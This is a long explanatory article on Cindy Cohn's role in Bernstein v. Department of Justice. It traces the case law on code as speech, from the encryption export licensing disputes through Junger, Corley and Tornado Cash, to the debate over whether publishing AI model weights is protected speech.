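# Cindy Cohn, Bernstein v. Department of Justice and the argument that AI code is protected speech

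## Encryption export rules, Cohn's case and the first ruling, 1992–1996

In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, filed in 1995, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the US government's power to make him get a licence before he published an encryption program. He was a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley. Cindy Cohn, then a young lawyer in private practice, led his legal team. The case produced the first US rulings that source code is speech under the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that bars government from abridging freedom of speech.

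Lawyers cite Bernstein in disputes about AI because the situations look similar: someone wants to put software on the internet, and officials who think it dangerous in the wrong hands turn to an export control, a rule requiring a government licence before an item or technology goes abroad or to a foreign person. Cohn later led the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties organisation, which has applied the principle that code is speech to AI software.

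Source code is a program in a language that people write and read, such as C. A program called a compiler translates it into object code, which a computer can run. Model weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that an AI model learns in training and uses to compute its output; nobody writes them line by line. A prior restraint is a rule or order that stops speech before publication, and a licence requirement is the classic example. The First Amendment covers speech if it applies to that speech at all, and protects it if the government's restriction then fails in court, so a program can be covered without being protected.

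### The munitions list and the meaning of "export"

The Arms Export Control Act let the president place items on the US Munitions List, and exporting a listed item generally required a licence. The State Department ran the list under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Cohn recalled in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Cindy Cohn on How to Sustain the Fight Against Authoritarianism*, that the list included surface-to-air missiles and tanks. It also included cryptographic software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information", wording from the regulations that Judge Marilyn Hall Patel quoted in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, her 1996 opinion for the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

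The government restricted encryption exports to protect its intelligence gathering. *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Fletcher, 1999), the later appeal opinion, quotes a State Department official who said that the spread of encryption would help foreign targets keep information from the United States. The official was referring to military communications as well as those of terrorists and drug smugglers.

The ITAR's export rule was written for weapons such as tanks and worked oddly when applied to text. It defined "export" to include disclosing technical data to a foreign person, even inside the United States, so a lecturer with a foreign student in the room could be an exporter. Bernstein wanted to post his program on sci.crypt, an internet discussion group used by cryptographers around the world, and he had no way to keep foreigners from reading it. Cohn told Kawasaki in *How Privacy's Defender Cindy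 Cohn Changed the Future of Encryption* that export meant putting the code where a foreign person could get it, which on the internet meant putting it anywhere. The Commerce Department rules that replaced these rules at the end of 1996 explicitly applied this definition to websites and bulletin boards.

In a 1994 letter, *Request for Commodity Jurisdiction Determination*, the US State Department decided that the printed edition of Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* needed no export licence because it was in the public domain. The department added that its decision did not extend to the book's two accompanying disks of source code.

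### How Snuffle worked

Bernstein's program exploited a different gap in the export rules, which exempted one-way hash functions. A hash function turns an input into an output of fixed length, usually shorter, and if the function is one-way, nobody can feasibly work back from the output to the input. A computer can therefore store only the hash of a password and compare hashes at login. Back (1997), in *snuffle.c*, a mailing-list post that reprinted Bernstein's code, guessed that the rules exempted these functions because people used them to make and check digital signatures, and the government allowed the export of software that only authenticated messages.

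In his sworn 1996 statement, *Declaration of Daniel J. Bernstein*, Bernstein recalled that the exemption "struck me as silly". He created Snuffle, a method for turning any one-way hash function into an encryption system, to show how little separated a permitted hash function from a controlled cipher. He wrote it to work with Snefru, a hash function by the cryptographer Ralph Merkle that Xerox gave away without an export licence.

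Bernstein (1990), in *snuffle, a very simple Snefru-based encryption package*, published an early version for American readers. The program treats each character as a number from 0 to 255, and sums that pass 255 wrap round to 0. It keeps two running lists of numbers, x and h, and works like this:

1. The sender and receiver agree on a secret key. The program stores the first 64 characters and uses the next 55 to start the list x.
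2. At the start, and again after every 32 characters of the message, the program combines the stored key with the 64 latest numbers in h. It feeds the result to the hash function, which returns 32 new numbers. Call these the mask, m.
3. For each message character p, the program computes x(n) = x(n−24) + x(n−55) + p(n). It then adds the next number of the mask: h(n) = x(n) + m(n).
4. It adds h(n) to the last encrypted character and sends the sum: c(n) = c(n−1) + h(n).

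To decrypt the message, the receiver first subtracts each encrypted character from the next to get h. The receiver then combines h with the secret key and runs the same hash function on the result to get the same mask. Subtracting the mask from h gives x, and subtracting the two earlier x values gives the message. An eavesdropper can also recover h, but cannot compute the mask without the key. The receiver can decrypt the message even though nobody can reverse the hash function, because both parties only run it forwards.

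Because Snuffle handles one character at a time, two people could use it for a live typed conversation. Bernstein (1992), in *Commodity Jurisdiction Request for snuffle 5.0 software*, told the State Department that the encrypting and decrypting parts were just 15 lines of C each and contained "no cryptographic technology per se". The strength of the encryption depended entirely on the hash function.

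This argument was hard to answer as a criticism of the rules, since the exempt component, Snefru, did all the cryptographic work and the controlled component, Snuffle, did some addition. It was less convincing as a reason why the rules did not apply to Snuffle. The list covered software that could keep information secret, and Snuffle combined with Snefru plainly could. Bernstein wrote in his letter that he foresaw people using Snuffle to exchange encrypted text.

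### The State Department's answers

In 1990 Bernstein had told readers not to send the program abroad without asking the appropriate agencies. When he asked in June 1992, an official named Gary Oncale advised him to submit his ideas through the procedure the State Department used to decide whether an item belonged on the munitions list. On June 30 he submitted an academic paper describing Snuffle and the two source code files, one for encrypting and one for decrypting. He explained that he wanted to post them on sci.crypt for academics to discuss.

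The reply took seven weeks. In *Request for Commodity Jurisdiction Determination*, dated August 20, Robinson (1992), director of the Office of Defense Trade Controls, classified Snuffle as a "defense article" that needed a licence before export. He described it as a stand-alone algorithm that was not part of a finished product, and added that a commercial product containing it might not fall under State Department control, so a company selling Snuffle inside a product might have faced fewer restrictions than a student giving it away for comment.

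In March 1993 Bernstein telephoned Charles Ray, a State Department official, to ask how the regulations' exception for information in the public domain worked. He asked whether someone could put an item from the munitions list in a public library. Ray said that "we don't have thought police", but that a person who did so knowingly might face sanctions if the material reached a foreign entity. When Bernstein pressed him for an example of something in the public domain that was still on the list, Ray could not think of one. Bernstein concluded that the exception was circular, because nobody could legally publish something until it was in the public domain, and it could not enter the public domain until somebody had published it. This is his interpretation of one call, given in a declaration written for litigation, though he attached a transcript.

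It was still unclear whether the 1992 answer applied to the paper. In July 1993 Bernstein split his work into five requests, ranging from mathematical description to working code, mainly to learn whether the government would classify the mathematics alone. The US State Department's *Request for Commodity Jurisdiction* (1993), dated October 5, put all five under the department's licensing authority. Bernstein had already appealed the first decision, with a copy to EFF's legal director, and received no reply.

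The department changed its position on June 29, 1995, four months after Bernstein sued. It told him that the paper was free of controls and that two sets of English instructions were "technical data", a separate category that the ITAR also regulated. Only the source code remained a defense article. Patel later called it "disquieting" that officials had apparently treated the paper as a weapon for nearly two years and acknowledged only once they were in court that they could not regulate it.

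Meanwhile, Bernstein had turned down Schneier's offer to print Snuffle in his book because he feared the regulations. He also held back other papers and programs.

### Cohn takes the case

EFF found Cohn through her friend John Gilmore, one of its founders. They had met in 1990, when he came to her housewarming party with a group of hackers. He later called to tell her about a graduate student who would go to jail as an arms dealer if he published some computer code. She asked whether the code blew things up. Gilmore said it kept things secret, and she said that sounded like a First Amendment problem. Cohn has told the story many times with little variation, most fully to Hendrix. In Cloudflare's *Fireside Chat*, she added that she was about four years out of law school at the time, and that Gilmore has since said he called her because she was one of the only lawyers he knew. Her official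 biography dates the start of her work with EFF to 1993, but in a talk hosted by the Internet Archive she placed the call in 1994.

Cohn was then working at McGlashan & Sarrail, a small firm in San Mateo, California, and persuaded it to let her take the case without charge. Lee Tien, a lawyer in Berkeley, soon joined her. M. Edward Ross of the San Francisco firm Steefel, Levitt & Weiss also worked on the case. EFF sponsored the case, helped to find the lawyers and organised amicus briefs (written arguments from people who were not parties). Cohn and Tien joined EFF's staff years later.

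Their first problem was that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the government's decisions about what belonged on the munitions list. They therefore challenged the constitutionality of the law and the regulations themselves, instead of asking the judge to decide whether Snuffle belonged on the list. One of their central arguments was that requiring a licence to publish is a prior restraint.

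That choice based the case on long-established law that favoured Cohn's side. US courts start from a heavy presumption against any scheme that makes people get official permission to speak, and the Supreme Court had applied it in 1971 when the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. If code was speech, Cohn's team did not need a new body of law for software. The *Plaintiff's Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (1996), which they filed after the first ruling, opens with the general question of when the government may require a citizen to submit "his ideas" for review before publication, without mentioning software or exports.

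The team still had to persuade a judge that code belonged in that tradition, and Cohn told Kawasaki that they relied on science to do so. They argued that the First Amendment has always protected the publication of scientific ideas, and that cryptographers published some of their ideas as code. Code was a very precise way of explaining how to do something, and they often compared it to a recipe. The argument is narrower than the slogan "code is speech" suggests, because it relies on a researcher publishing readable text so that colleagues can test it. Cohn said the argument was especially strong in that setting.

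Tien used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain memoranda in which Justice Department lawyers had doubted that the export rules were constitutional. One, from 1978, concluded that the technical data provisions were "directed at communication" and called for a stricter test than the one the government was now asking the court to apply.

Cohn also wanted Judge Patel to see who cared about the outcome. She told the Mountain View Voice that some 30 "tie-dyed, rag-tag hackers" came to every hearing, and she thinks they helped Patel see the case as a question about the future of the internet as well as national security. Outsiders can't check whether they did, and Patel's opinion rests on legal precedent.

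### The ruling of April 15, 1996

The government asked Patel to dismiss the case before trial. It argued that the courts had no power to hear it and that Bernstein had no First Amendment claim because source code was conduct rather than speech. On the first point, Patel agreed with Cohn's team that Congress had barred courts from reviewing individual listing decisions but not from hearing constitutional challenges to the law.

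On the second point, the government relied on flag-burning cases in which the Supreme Court had asked whether an act was meant to convey a particular message and whether people were likely to understand it. The government argued that encryption code failed this test because its purpose was to work, not to communicate. Patel replied that courts ask those questions only when there are no spoken or written words, and Snuffle was written in a language. She relied on a recent appeals court decision about an English-only rule in Arizona. That decision had treated any regulation of language as a regulation of speech, although the Supreme Court had already agreed to review it. In the best-known line of her opinion, Patel concluded that she could find "no meaningful difference" between computer language, particularly high-level languages such as C, and German or French.

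The government's better argument was that an English description of software informs the mind, whereas source code actually lets someone encrypt data. Patel thought this implied that the more useful a piece of writing was, the less it counted as speech, and she found no support for that in First Amendment law. Recipes and do-it-yourself manuals are functional but still count as speech, and so does music, even as holes in a player-piano roll that operates the instrument without a musician. She reasoned that computer language, like music and mathematical equations, communicates, either to a computer or to people who can read it. She also found support in copyright law, which treats programs as literary works, but warned against taking that analogy too far.

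These comparisons make a good case that the First Amendment covers source code, but a much weaker one that it protects the code from restriction. A reader of German has to understand a sentence before acting on it, while a compiler will turn source code into a working cipher for someone who understands none of it. When Bernstein's lawyers argued that source code on paper was not functional at all, Patel called the argument "specious" because anyone could convert the code so easily. But she thought function did not matter "at this stage". Another of her examples, technical information about building a hydrogen bomb, came from a 1979 case in which the judge had accepted that a magazine article was speech but blocked its publication.

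Patel wrote briefly that even object code "operates as a 'language'" and still contains the text of the source program, translated for the machine. Her formal finding, however, was that "source code is speech". Bernstein had submitted only source code, and in a footnote Patel left open whether low-level languages, those closest to the machine, count as speech. Taken alone, her remarks on object code would extend the ruling to software that almost nobody can read, but they were not needed for the finding, so they bind no later court. They also depend on a human-written original to translate.

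The government argued that even if Snuffle was expressive, the court should apply the lenient test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). That test, a form of intermediate scrutiny, applies to rules not aimed at a message and requires them to serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than needed. Patel doubted that it was the right test for speech, but used it provisionally because the two sides had not yet argued the point. She thought the government had a strong case that the rules served national security, but could not say it had a strong case that they were unrelated to suppressing expression or reached no further than necessary.

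Bernstein only had to show that his claims were "colorable", meaning not frivolous, and Patel found that nearly all of them were. For example, the government had insisted that the regulations were clear to anyone of ordinary intelligence, but she pointed out that the office in charge of them had misclassified Bernstein's paper. She did not decide whether the licence requirement was unconstitutional. She ended by stressing that she had decided only that source code is speech for First Amendment purposes and that the court could hear the case.

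The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Federal Court Denies Government's Motion to Dismiss Bernstein Case* (1996), issued two days after the ruling, overstated it by reporting that Patel had found Snuffle's source code to be speech "protected from prior restraint by the First Amendment". She had found only that the First Amendment covered the code and that the claim of prior restraint deserved a hearing. Further down, the press release correctly explained that the decision allowed Bernstein to continue his lawsuit.

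The licence requirement therefore stayed in force, and Bernstein still could not post his program. His new employer, the University of Illinois at Chicago, had asked him to teach cryptography in the spring of 1997. He planned to put Snuffle on the course website, and he did not check his students' citizenship. Patel struck down the licence requirement in December 1996.

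## The licensing rulings and what later courts kept of them, 1996–2022

After ruling in April 1996 that source code is speech, Patel still had to decide whether the government could require a licence to publish it. US courts allow some licensing of speech, under conditions the Supreme Court set out in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time, so that it cannot suppress speech by not answering. If it refuses a licence, it must go to court and prove that the refusal is justified, and the court must rule promptly.

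### The State Department's rules fall, December 1996

On December 9, 1996, in her second ruling for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Patel found that the ITAR met none of these conditions. She called the licensing system "a paradigm of standardless discretion". The State Department had no deadline for deciding on a licence. Courts could not review what went on the munitions list, and no official had to justify a refusal to a judge. The department could also revoke a licence whenever it thought this "otherwise advisable".

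The government had barely discussed prior restraint in its briefs on software. It again asked for intermediate scrutiny, arguing that the rules controlled encryption because of its function, not its ideas. Patel answered that a licensing scheme can be unlawful even if its purpose is unrelated to content, because an official with no criteria and no deadline can favour some speakers and stall others. She cited a National Research Council report in which companies admitted to muting their criticism of the export rules because they feared it would hurt their next application.

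Patel also rejected the government's national security argument for the rules. She applied a standard from the Pentagon Papers case, which requires the government to show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The government's general wish to keep reading foreign messages fell well short of that standard.

Patel declined to decide whether, as Bernstein's lawyers argued, the First Amendment includes a right to speak confidentially and therefore favours encryption as such. Snuffle was speech, she wrote, "not because it enables encryption, but because it is itself speech". That reasoning helped people who publish ciphers but not people who only want to use them. She also suspected that the ITAR's controls on technical data violated the First Amendment, but a 1978 appeals court decision upholding them bound her. She blocked those controls only where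 they concerned cryptography.

### The move to the Commerce Department and the 1997 ruling

The government had already begun to replace the rules Patel struck down. On November 15, 1996, President Clinton ordered authority over nonmilitary encryption moved from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which issued its own regulations on December 30. Clinton's order turned the government's argument in court into a regulation by declaring that the controls applied because of the software's "functional capacity" and not its informational value.

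Bernstein was no better off. The Commerce Department generally exempted published software, university research and teaching material from its controls, but it withheld these exemptions from encryption software. It required no licence for a printed book of encryption code but did for the same code on a disk, a distinction Patel found "intriguing if somewhat baffling". Officials had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. Courts still could not review the decision. Cohn's team added the Commerce Department to the lawsuit and started again.

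They first argued this time that the president had exceeded his powers. The Commerce rules rested partly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets presidents restrict foreign transactions in an emergency, but not the export of "information or informational materials". Patel rejected the argument on August 25, 1997, in her third ruling for the US District Court for the Northern District of California. She reasoned that Congress had excluded goods under existing export controls from that protection, and that encryption was now among those goods.

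The constitutional argument succeeded again. The government argued that Bernstein could not challenge the new rules as a whole, because exporting encryption is not usually a way of expressing anything. It did not claim that they worked very differently from the old ones. It cited a Seattle ban on sitting on pavements, which is not a law about speech even though a person can sit down in protest. Patel thought the rules were more like a city's permit requirement for newspaper racks, which the Supreme Court had struck down in 1988 because the mayor could refuse permits at will. The Commerce rules covered encryption software by name, and so singled out a whole field of research.

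Patel criticised both sides for exaggerating. Bernstein's lawyers wrote as if once a court had called something speech, its consequences no longer mattered, and the government's lawyers wrote as if they could separate what code does from what it communicates. She called her own finding "rather narrow" and said officials could regulate encryption source code as long as they respected the First Amendment.

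Her injunction against the rules had almost no practical effect. Three days later she suspended it until September 8. According to the Department of Justice's *Judge Stays Order in Encryption Case* (1997), she also announced that it would cover only Bernstein and his program during an appeal. Bernstein's chronology of the case's filings, *Bernstein v. United States*, lists a September 22 appeals court order that suspended the injunction until the appeal was over.

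### The Ninth Circuit's decision of May 6, 1999

Cohn argued the appeal in December 1997 before three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. In May 1999 they ruled for Bernstein, two to one. Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for the majority, faulted the Commerce rules for making scientists get a licence before publishing, giving officials unlimited discretion, and lacking adequate procedural safeguards.

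The second fault was that officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", a standard Fletcher thought "little better than no constraint at all". The government promised that officials would not discriminate, but First Amendment law does not let a licensing scheme depend on their good faith. The third fault was procedural. Referral to the president could make the 90-day limit meaningless, the department had to decide internal appeals only "within a reasonable time", and applicants could not go to court.

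The first fault depended on whether the rules restricted expression at all, and Fletcher relied on evidence from working scientists to answer that. Harold Abelson, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had explained in a sworn statement that mathematics often defines what something is, while computer science describes how to do it. The square root of X is the number that gives X when multiplied by itself, but this definition does not show how to find it. An ancient method is to guess a number g, replace it with the average of g and X/g, and repeat until the answer is close enough. For the square root of 2, a first guess of 1 leads to 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. Abelson wrote out the same method as a short program, which another programmer could read as an exact statement of it.

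Fletcher concluded that cryptographers use source code as mathematicians use equations and economists use graphs. Cryptographers could describe their methods in English, but the details matter, and colleagues can compile and test the code. Bernstein's ability to explain himself in other ways did not help the government's case. Fletcher observed that Adam Smith wrote *The Wealth of Nations* without equations, and that this would hardly justify censoring economics papers that contain them. Snuffle was a good example of expressive code because it could not encrypt anything without a separate hash function and Bernstein had written it partly to criticise the export rules.

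The government again argued that source code, unlike a recipe or a blueprint, can control a computer without informing anybody. Fletcher replied that source code cannot control a computer directly, because somebody has to compile it first. This is a weak point, and Patel had dismissed a similar one in 1996. Fletcher made a better point when she wrote that the government was in effect arguing that "one drop of 'direct functionality'" removes all protection from expression. Computers would soon obey spoken commands, she wrote, and that should not give officials power to license speech.

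She stressed that the holding was narrow. "We do not hold that all software is expressive", she wrote, and added that much of it surely is not. The majority did not decide whether the rules targeted content, a finding that would have required the strictest constitutional test. It also did not have to weigh the dangers of encryption, because the government never argued that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger national security.

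The majority also expressed no opinion on object code. Bernstein had not submitted any, and neither side had offered evidence that cryptographers use it to express ideas. Patel's order nevertheless covered object code and encryption hardware, and Fletcher left it intact because the regulations treated software, hardware and technology together. She thought that separating them would require rewriting the regulations line by line, which was a job for the executive branch. The decision would therefore have freed object code from these rules without settling whether it was speech.

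Bright, whose vote made the majority, wrote a short concurrence. He joined Fletcher because source code lets programmers communicate with each other, but he accepted the dissenter's point that it also controls computers and "in that regard" has no First Amendment protection. He suggested that the Supreme Court might want to take the case.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He regarded source code mainly as a convenient tool for building an encryption machine without writing out ones and zeros. He reasoned that very few people can read it, and that most people who want encryption code want to keep their messages secret, not discuss the program. He therefore considered exporting it "more like conduct than speech". The Commerce Department also controlled encryption hardware but left printed articles alone, which suggested to Nelson that it was concerned with the code's function rather than its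 ideas.

Nelson accepted that academics like Bernstein use code to express ideas, and he would have sent the case back so that Patel could decide whether the rules were unconstitutional as applied to Bernstein's own work. But he opposed allowing a facial challenge, which lets one person overturn a rule for everybody without first applying for a licence. A court allows this against a licensing rule only if the rule targets speech or conduct commonly associated with it, so the judges were disagreeing about how typical Bernstein's use of code to express ideas was. Fletcher answered that Bernstein had filed extensive expert evidence that people often use source code to communicate, and that the government had filed nothing to contradict it. That was a fair answer on this record, but it left the government free to bring better evidence in the next case.

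### How the case ended

The ruling stood for less than five months. The government asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case en banc, before a larger panel of its judges. On September 30, 1999, the court agreed and withdrew the three-judge opinion.

The rehearing never took place. In January 2000 the Commerce Department loosened its rules so that people could post publicly available encryption source code without a licence if they notified the government. Cohn's team objected in a letter, quoted by McCullagh (2003) in *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly*, that Bernstein would have to notify both the department and the National Security Agency when he published code online, but not on paper. But the regulations before the appeals court had changed, and in March both sides recommended returning the case to Patel. The court did so on April 11.

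Bernstein filed a new complaint in January 2002, with other lawyers now in charge. That April, *Plaintiff's Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (Winter, Pace and colleagues, 2002) asked Patel to rule against the new regulations. Cohn was not among the lawyers named on the brief. In August Bernstein began representing himself. At a hearing on October 18, 2002, the government's lawyer, Tony Coppolino, said it would not enforce several parts of the rules. He told Patel that officials did not want an email every time researchers at a conference changed an algorithm, according to *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003).

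Patel relied on these assurances and dismissed the case without deciding whether the regulations were constitutional. She wrote that Bernstein could come back if the government made "a concrete threat of enforcement" over a specific activity. According to Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to, the case was dismissed on ripeness grounds, meaning the dispute was not yet real enough for a court to decide.

The court record does not support accounts that say the two sides settled. Bernstein (2002) said in a sworn statement that on March 1 of that year he had proposed an agreement under which the government would not penalise his exchanges with colleagues at conferences. Eight weeks later both sides filed motions asking Patel to rule in their favour, so the proposal evidently failed. Bernstein's chronology lists no settlement. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of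 Justice* records the government as the winner, with no relief for Bernstein.

Bernstein lost because nobody was threatening him any longer, but sources differ on when. The Clearinghouse dates the final ruling to July 8, 2003, and says Patel found he had no standing, meaning no concrete injury to sue over. McCullagh reported that she dismissed the case on October 15, and Open Access News' *OA to encryption software now OK, sometimes* (2003) gave the same date, though both may have taken it from Bernstein's press release of that day.

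The most famous opinion in the case has no binding force because the appeals court withdrew it, although a judge who finds its reasoning convincing may still adopt it. EFF's *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* summarises the 1999 decision as a ruling that source code is protected speech, which is correct as history but does not describe current law. No higher court overturned Patel's rulings on the merits, but a district judge's decisions do not bind other judges.

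### *Junger v. Daley* and *Universal City Studios v. Corley*

The principle survived in another court. Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. A district judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that people export encryption code overwhelmingly for what it does, not to communicate ideas. Nelson quoted that ruling at length in his dissent.

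On April 4, 2000, a week before the Ninth Circuit sent Bernstein's case back, the Sixth Circuit reversed the district court in *Junger v. Daley*, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because it is "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas about ...". It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. This answered Nelson's point that few people understand code, but not his point about why most people want it. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a post on a law blog, called *Junger* the leading case on cryptography now that Bernstein's had ended. Its author had doubted that Junger should sue, since Junger seemed able to teach law without source code, but now admitted being wrong.

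*Junger* binds federal courts only in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, and it settled less than its wording suggests. The Sixth Circuit used "protects" where "covers" would have been more exact. It said that intermediate scrutiny applied and that courts should consider what encryption software can do when weighing the government's interest in controlling it. It then sent the case back to the district judge to examine the loosened rules, without deciding whether any licence requirement was unlawful. The legal scholar Orin Kerr soon criticised its reasoning as far too broad.

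*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) showed how a restriction on code could survive. Film studios encrypted their DVDs so that only licensed players could show them, and a program called DeCSS removed the encryption. Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, posted the program's source code and object code on its website with an article about it. Eight studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that bans distributing tools for breaking copy protection. A district judge ordered Corley to take the program down and stop linking to other sites that offered it. Cohn and Tien, by then at EFF, were among his lawyers on appeal.

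The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, agreed that code is speech. It said a program does not lose First Amendment coverage because it is written in code, since it can inform a human reader as well as instruct a computer. But the judges then distinguished the information DeCSS conveyed to programmers from what it did on a computer. Unlike a recipe, which produces nothing until a person understands it and decides to act, DeCSS could unlock a film almost at once for someone who understood none of the code, and the unlocked copy could spread worldwide over the internet.

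The court concluded that the law and the order against Corley were aimed at what DeCSS did, so intermediate scrutiny applied. It found that preventing film piracy was a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas. Corley's lawyers argued that the government could have chosen measures less harmful to speech, but the test required only that the restriction not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The court could not see how to stop DeCSS from working while leaving people free to post it, and it upheld the order's bans on both posting the program and linking to it.

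*Corley* dealt with a type of rule that the Bernstein courts had not considered. Patel and Fletcher objected to officials who could refuse or delay permission without giving reasons to a judge. Congress had banned tools like DeCSS outright, so no licensing official was involved in Corley's case, and a judge had heard both sides before ordering him to stop. The two results are consistent, and they suggest that a government trying to restrict code has a better chance with a clear ban aimed at what the code does than with an open-ended licence.

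### Tornado Cash, 2022

EFF returned to the principle in August 2022, when the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that pools cryptocurrency payments to hide who paid whom. The Treasury said North Korean hackers had used the service to launder stolen money. The department acted under the same emergency powers law that the government had used for encryption in 1996. Tornado Cash was largely open-source software, and the code-hosting company GitHub responded to the sanctions by taking the code offline and suspending its developers' accounts.

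Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who used the code in his teaching, put a copy back on GitHub, and EFF represented him. EFF cited *Bernstein* and argued that the government could pursue money launderers but not stop people from publishing or studying the program. In September the Treasury stated that Americans could copy the code, post it online and teach it, but could not use the service for transactions. Green never had to test his argument in court.

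## Whether the argument covers AI model weights, from 2023

In 2023 officials in Washington began to consider limits on powerful AI models, and lawyers had to ask whether the First Amendment covers publishing model weights as it covers publishing source code. Bernstein wrote Snuffle by hand in a language his colleagues could read, but a computer produces weights during training, and nobody can read them the way a programmer reads C.

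### EFF's advice to Congress

EFF's *Framework for Legislating on Artificial Intelligence*, from July 2023, barely addressed that question. EFF urged Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, such as automated decisions in employment, housing and criminal justice, rather than the technology itself. It opposed blanket limits on computing power and a federal commission with the power to license AI developers. It strongly supported open-source AI, which in its view carried "no inherent danger", and rejected the idea that the country needed AI regulation to avoid catastrophe.

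EFF defended all these positions on policy grounds. It argued that licensing would leave AI development to the largest companies, that limits on computing power would hurt innovation and be nearly impossible to enforce, and that open tools would give regulators more independent experts to consult. Its only First Amendment claim was that the Constitution protects scraping, the automated copying of publicly available data. Although EFF had sponsored Bernstein's case against a licensing scheme, it did not call AI licensing a prior restraint. The document is short and written for legislators, so the omission doesn't prove that EFF doubted the argument, but the framework is not evidence that EFF considers weights to be speech. It lists Ernesto Falcon, a senior legislative counsel, as the contact and does not mention Cohn.

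### The Commerce Department's inquiry

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The order concerned models that had at least tens of billions of weights and could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) invited public comments until March 27, 2024. Alan Estevez, who ran the department's export controls, had meanwhile said publicly that his team was discussing large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots.

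The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, organised a joint response. Their letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), went to the commerce secretary on March 25. Twenty-three organisations, including EFF, and 24 academics, including Bruce Schneier, who wrote *Applied Cryptography*, signed it. Cohn did not sign, and EFF does not appear to have filed its own comment.

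Most of the letter was about policy. The signatories wanted officials to measure the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add to what people can already do with closed models and older tools. They made the constitutional argument only in part of one sentence and a footnote, warning that courts "may find" that export controls on publishing weights implicate the First Amendment. The footnote cited *Junger* and the withdrawn Ninth Circuit opinion in *Bernstein*. It quoted Fletcher's conclusion that encryption software is expressive, but an ellipsis replaced the words that limited this to software "in its source code form" and as cryptographers use it. Those were the most important words in the passage for a dispute about weights, which are not source code. CDT (2024) quoted them in full in its own, longer comment.

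NTIA received 332 comments. In July 2024, its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* concluded that the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to let developers keep releasing weights, to monitor the risks and to prepare to restrict access if the risks grew. As a result, there was no restriction to challenge in court.

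The agency also explained that the release of weights worries officials because users can retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can neither see what they do with it nor take it back. The French company Mistral had released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it. These risks make EFF's "no inherent danger" hard to defend as a general rule. A government might want to approve releases in advance, since punishing a developer afterwards would not recall the file, but courts applying the law on prior restraint treat advance approval with the most suspicion.

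### The argument that weights are speech

The joint letter did not spell out how the encryption cases would extend to weights. CDT supplied much of the reasoning, and the lawyer Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, added more. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Publishing source code is speech, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.
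2. Speech does not lose its coverage because few people can read it or because it also operates a machine. The *Corley* court remarked that a novel written in ones and zeros would be as much speech as one in English.
3. Weights contain information about human expression, drawn from material that the developers selected.
4. Publishing weights therefore communicates information, and the First Amendment covers it.
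5. A rule that makes developers get permission before publishing weights is a prior restraint. It needs the safeguards that the encryption rules lacked.

Courts have already accepted the claims about source code, and the conclusion about licensing follows fairly easily if the First Amendment covers weights. The difficult step is extending the argument from code to weights. CDT wrote that weights "are not code" and compared them to a very complex database that only machines can read. It acknowledged that this might matter, because the judges in the earlier cases had cared that at least some people could read the programs.

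CDT then argued that weights may be more expressive than encryption code, because they reflect the characteristics of a vast amount of human writing and imagery and produce new text or pictures when run. This uses "expressive" in a different sense from Fletcher, who called source code expressive because cryptographers used it to communicate with each other. CDT's reason, that software can use weights to produce expression, would also apply to a piano. Patel's example in 1996 was a player-piano roll, which, unlike a piano, stores a particular tune.

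CDT also overstated its precedent when it wrote that the *Junger* court had found the government's justification inadequate. The Sixth Circuit sent that question back to the district judge.

Paradis gave a more specific account of what weights express, and limited it to language models. Companies decide what their models learn from and how much each source counts. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies moderate posts, the Supreme Court had said that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is itself expressive. Paradis reasoned that a language model is such a compilation, so laws aimed at its size, development or distribution should face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and a narrowly tailored rule.

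Paradis did not think it mattered that people cannot read weights. Nobody can read the pits on a compact disc either, and a recorded song is still speech. The comparison only partly supports him, because a CD player plays the song the musicians recorded, while a language model usually produces sentences that nobody wrote. He conceded that models abstract from their sources far more than ordinary compression does, but he saw nothing in existing law that made this decisive.

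EFF's 2023 framework complicates his argument. EFF defended AI training under copyright law by emphasising how little of each work a model retains, sometimes less than one byte per image. Both positions can be true, since statistics about speech may be information that people have a right to publish. But retaining less of its sources makes a model less like a compilation of them.

### Rozenshtein's reply and Kerr's padlock

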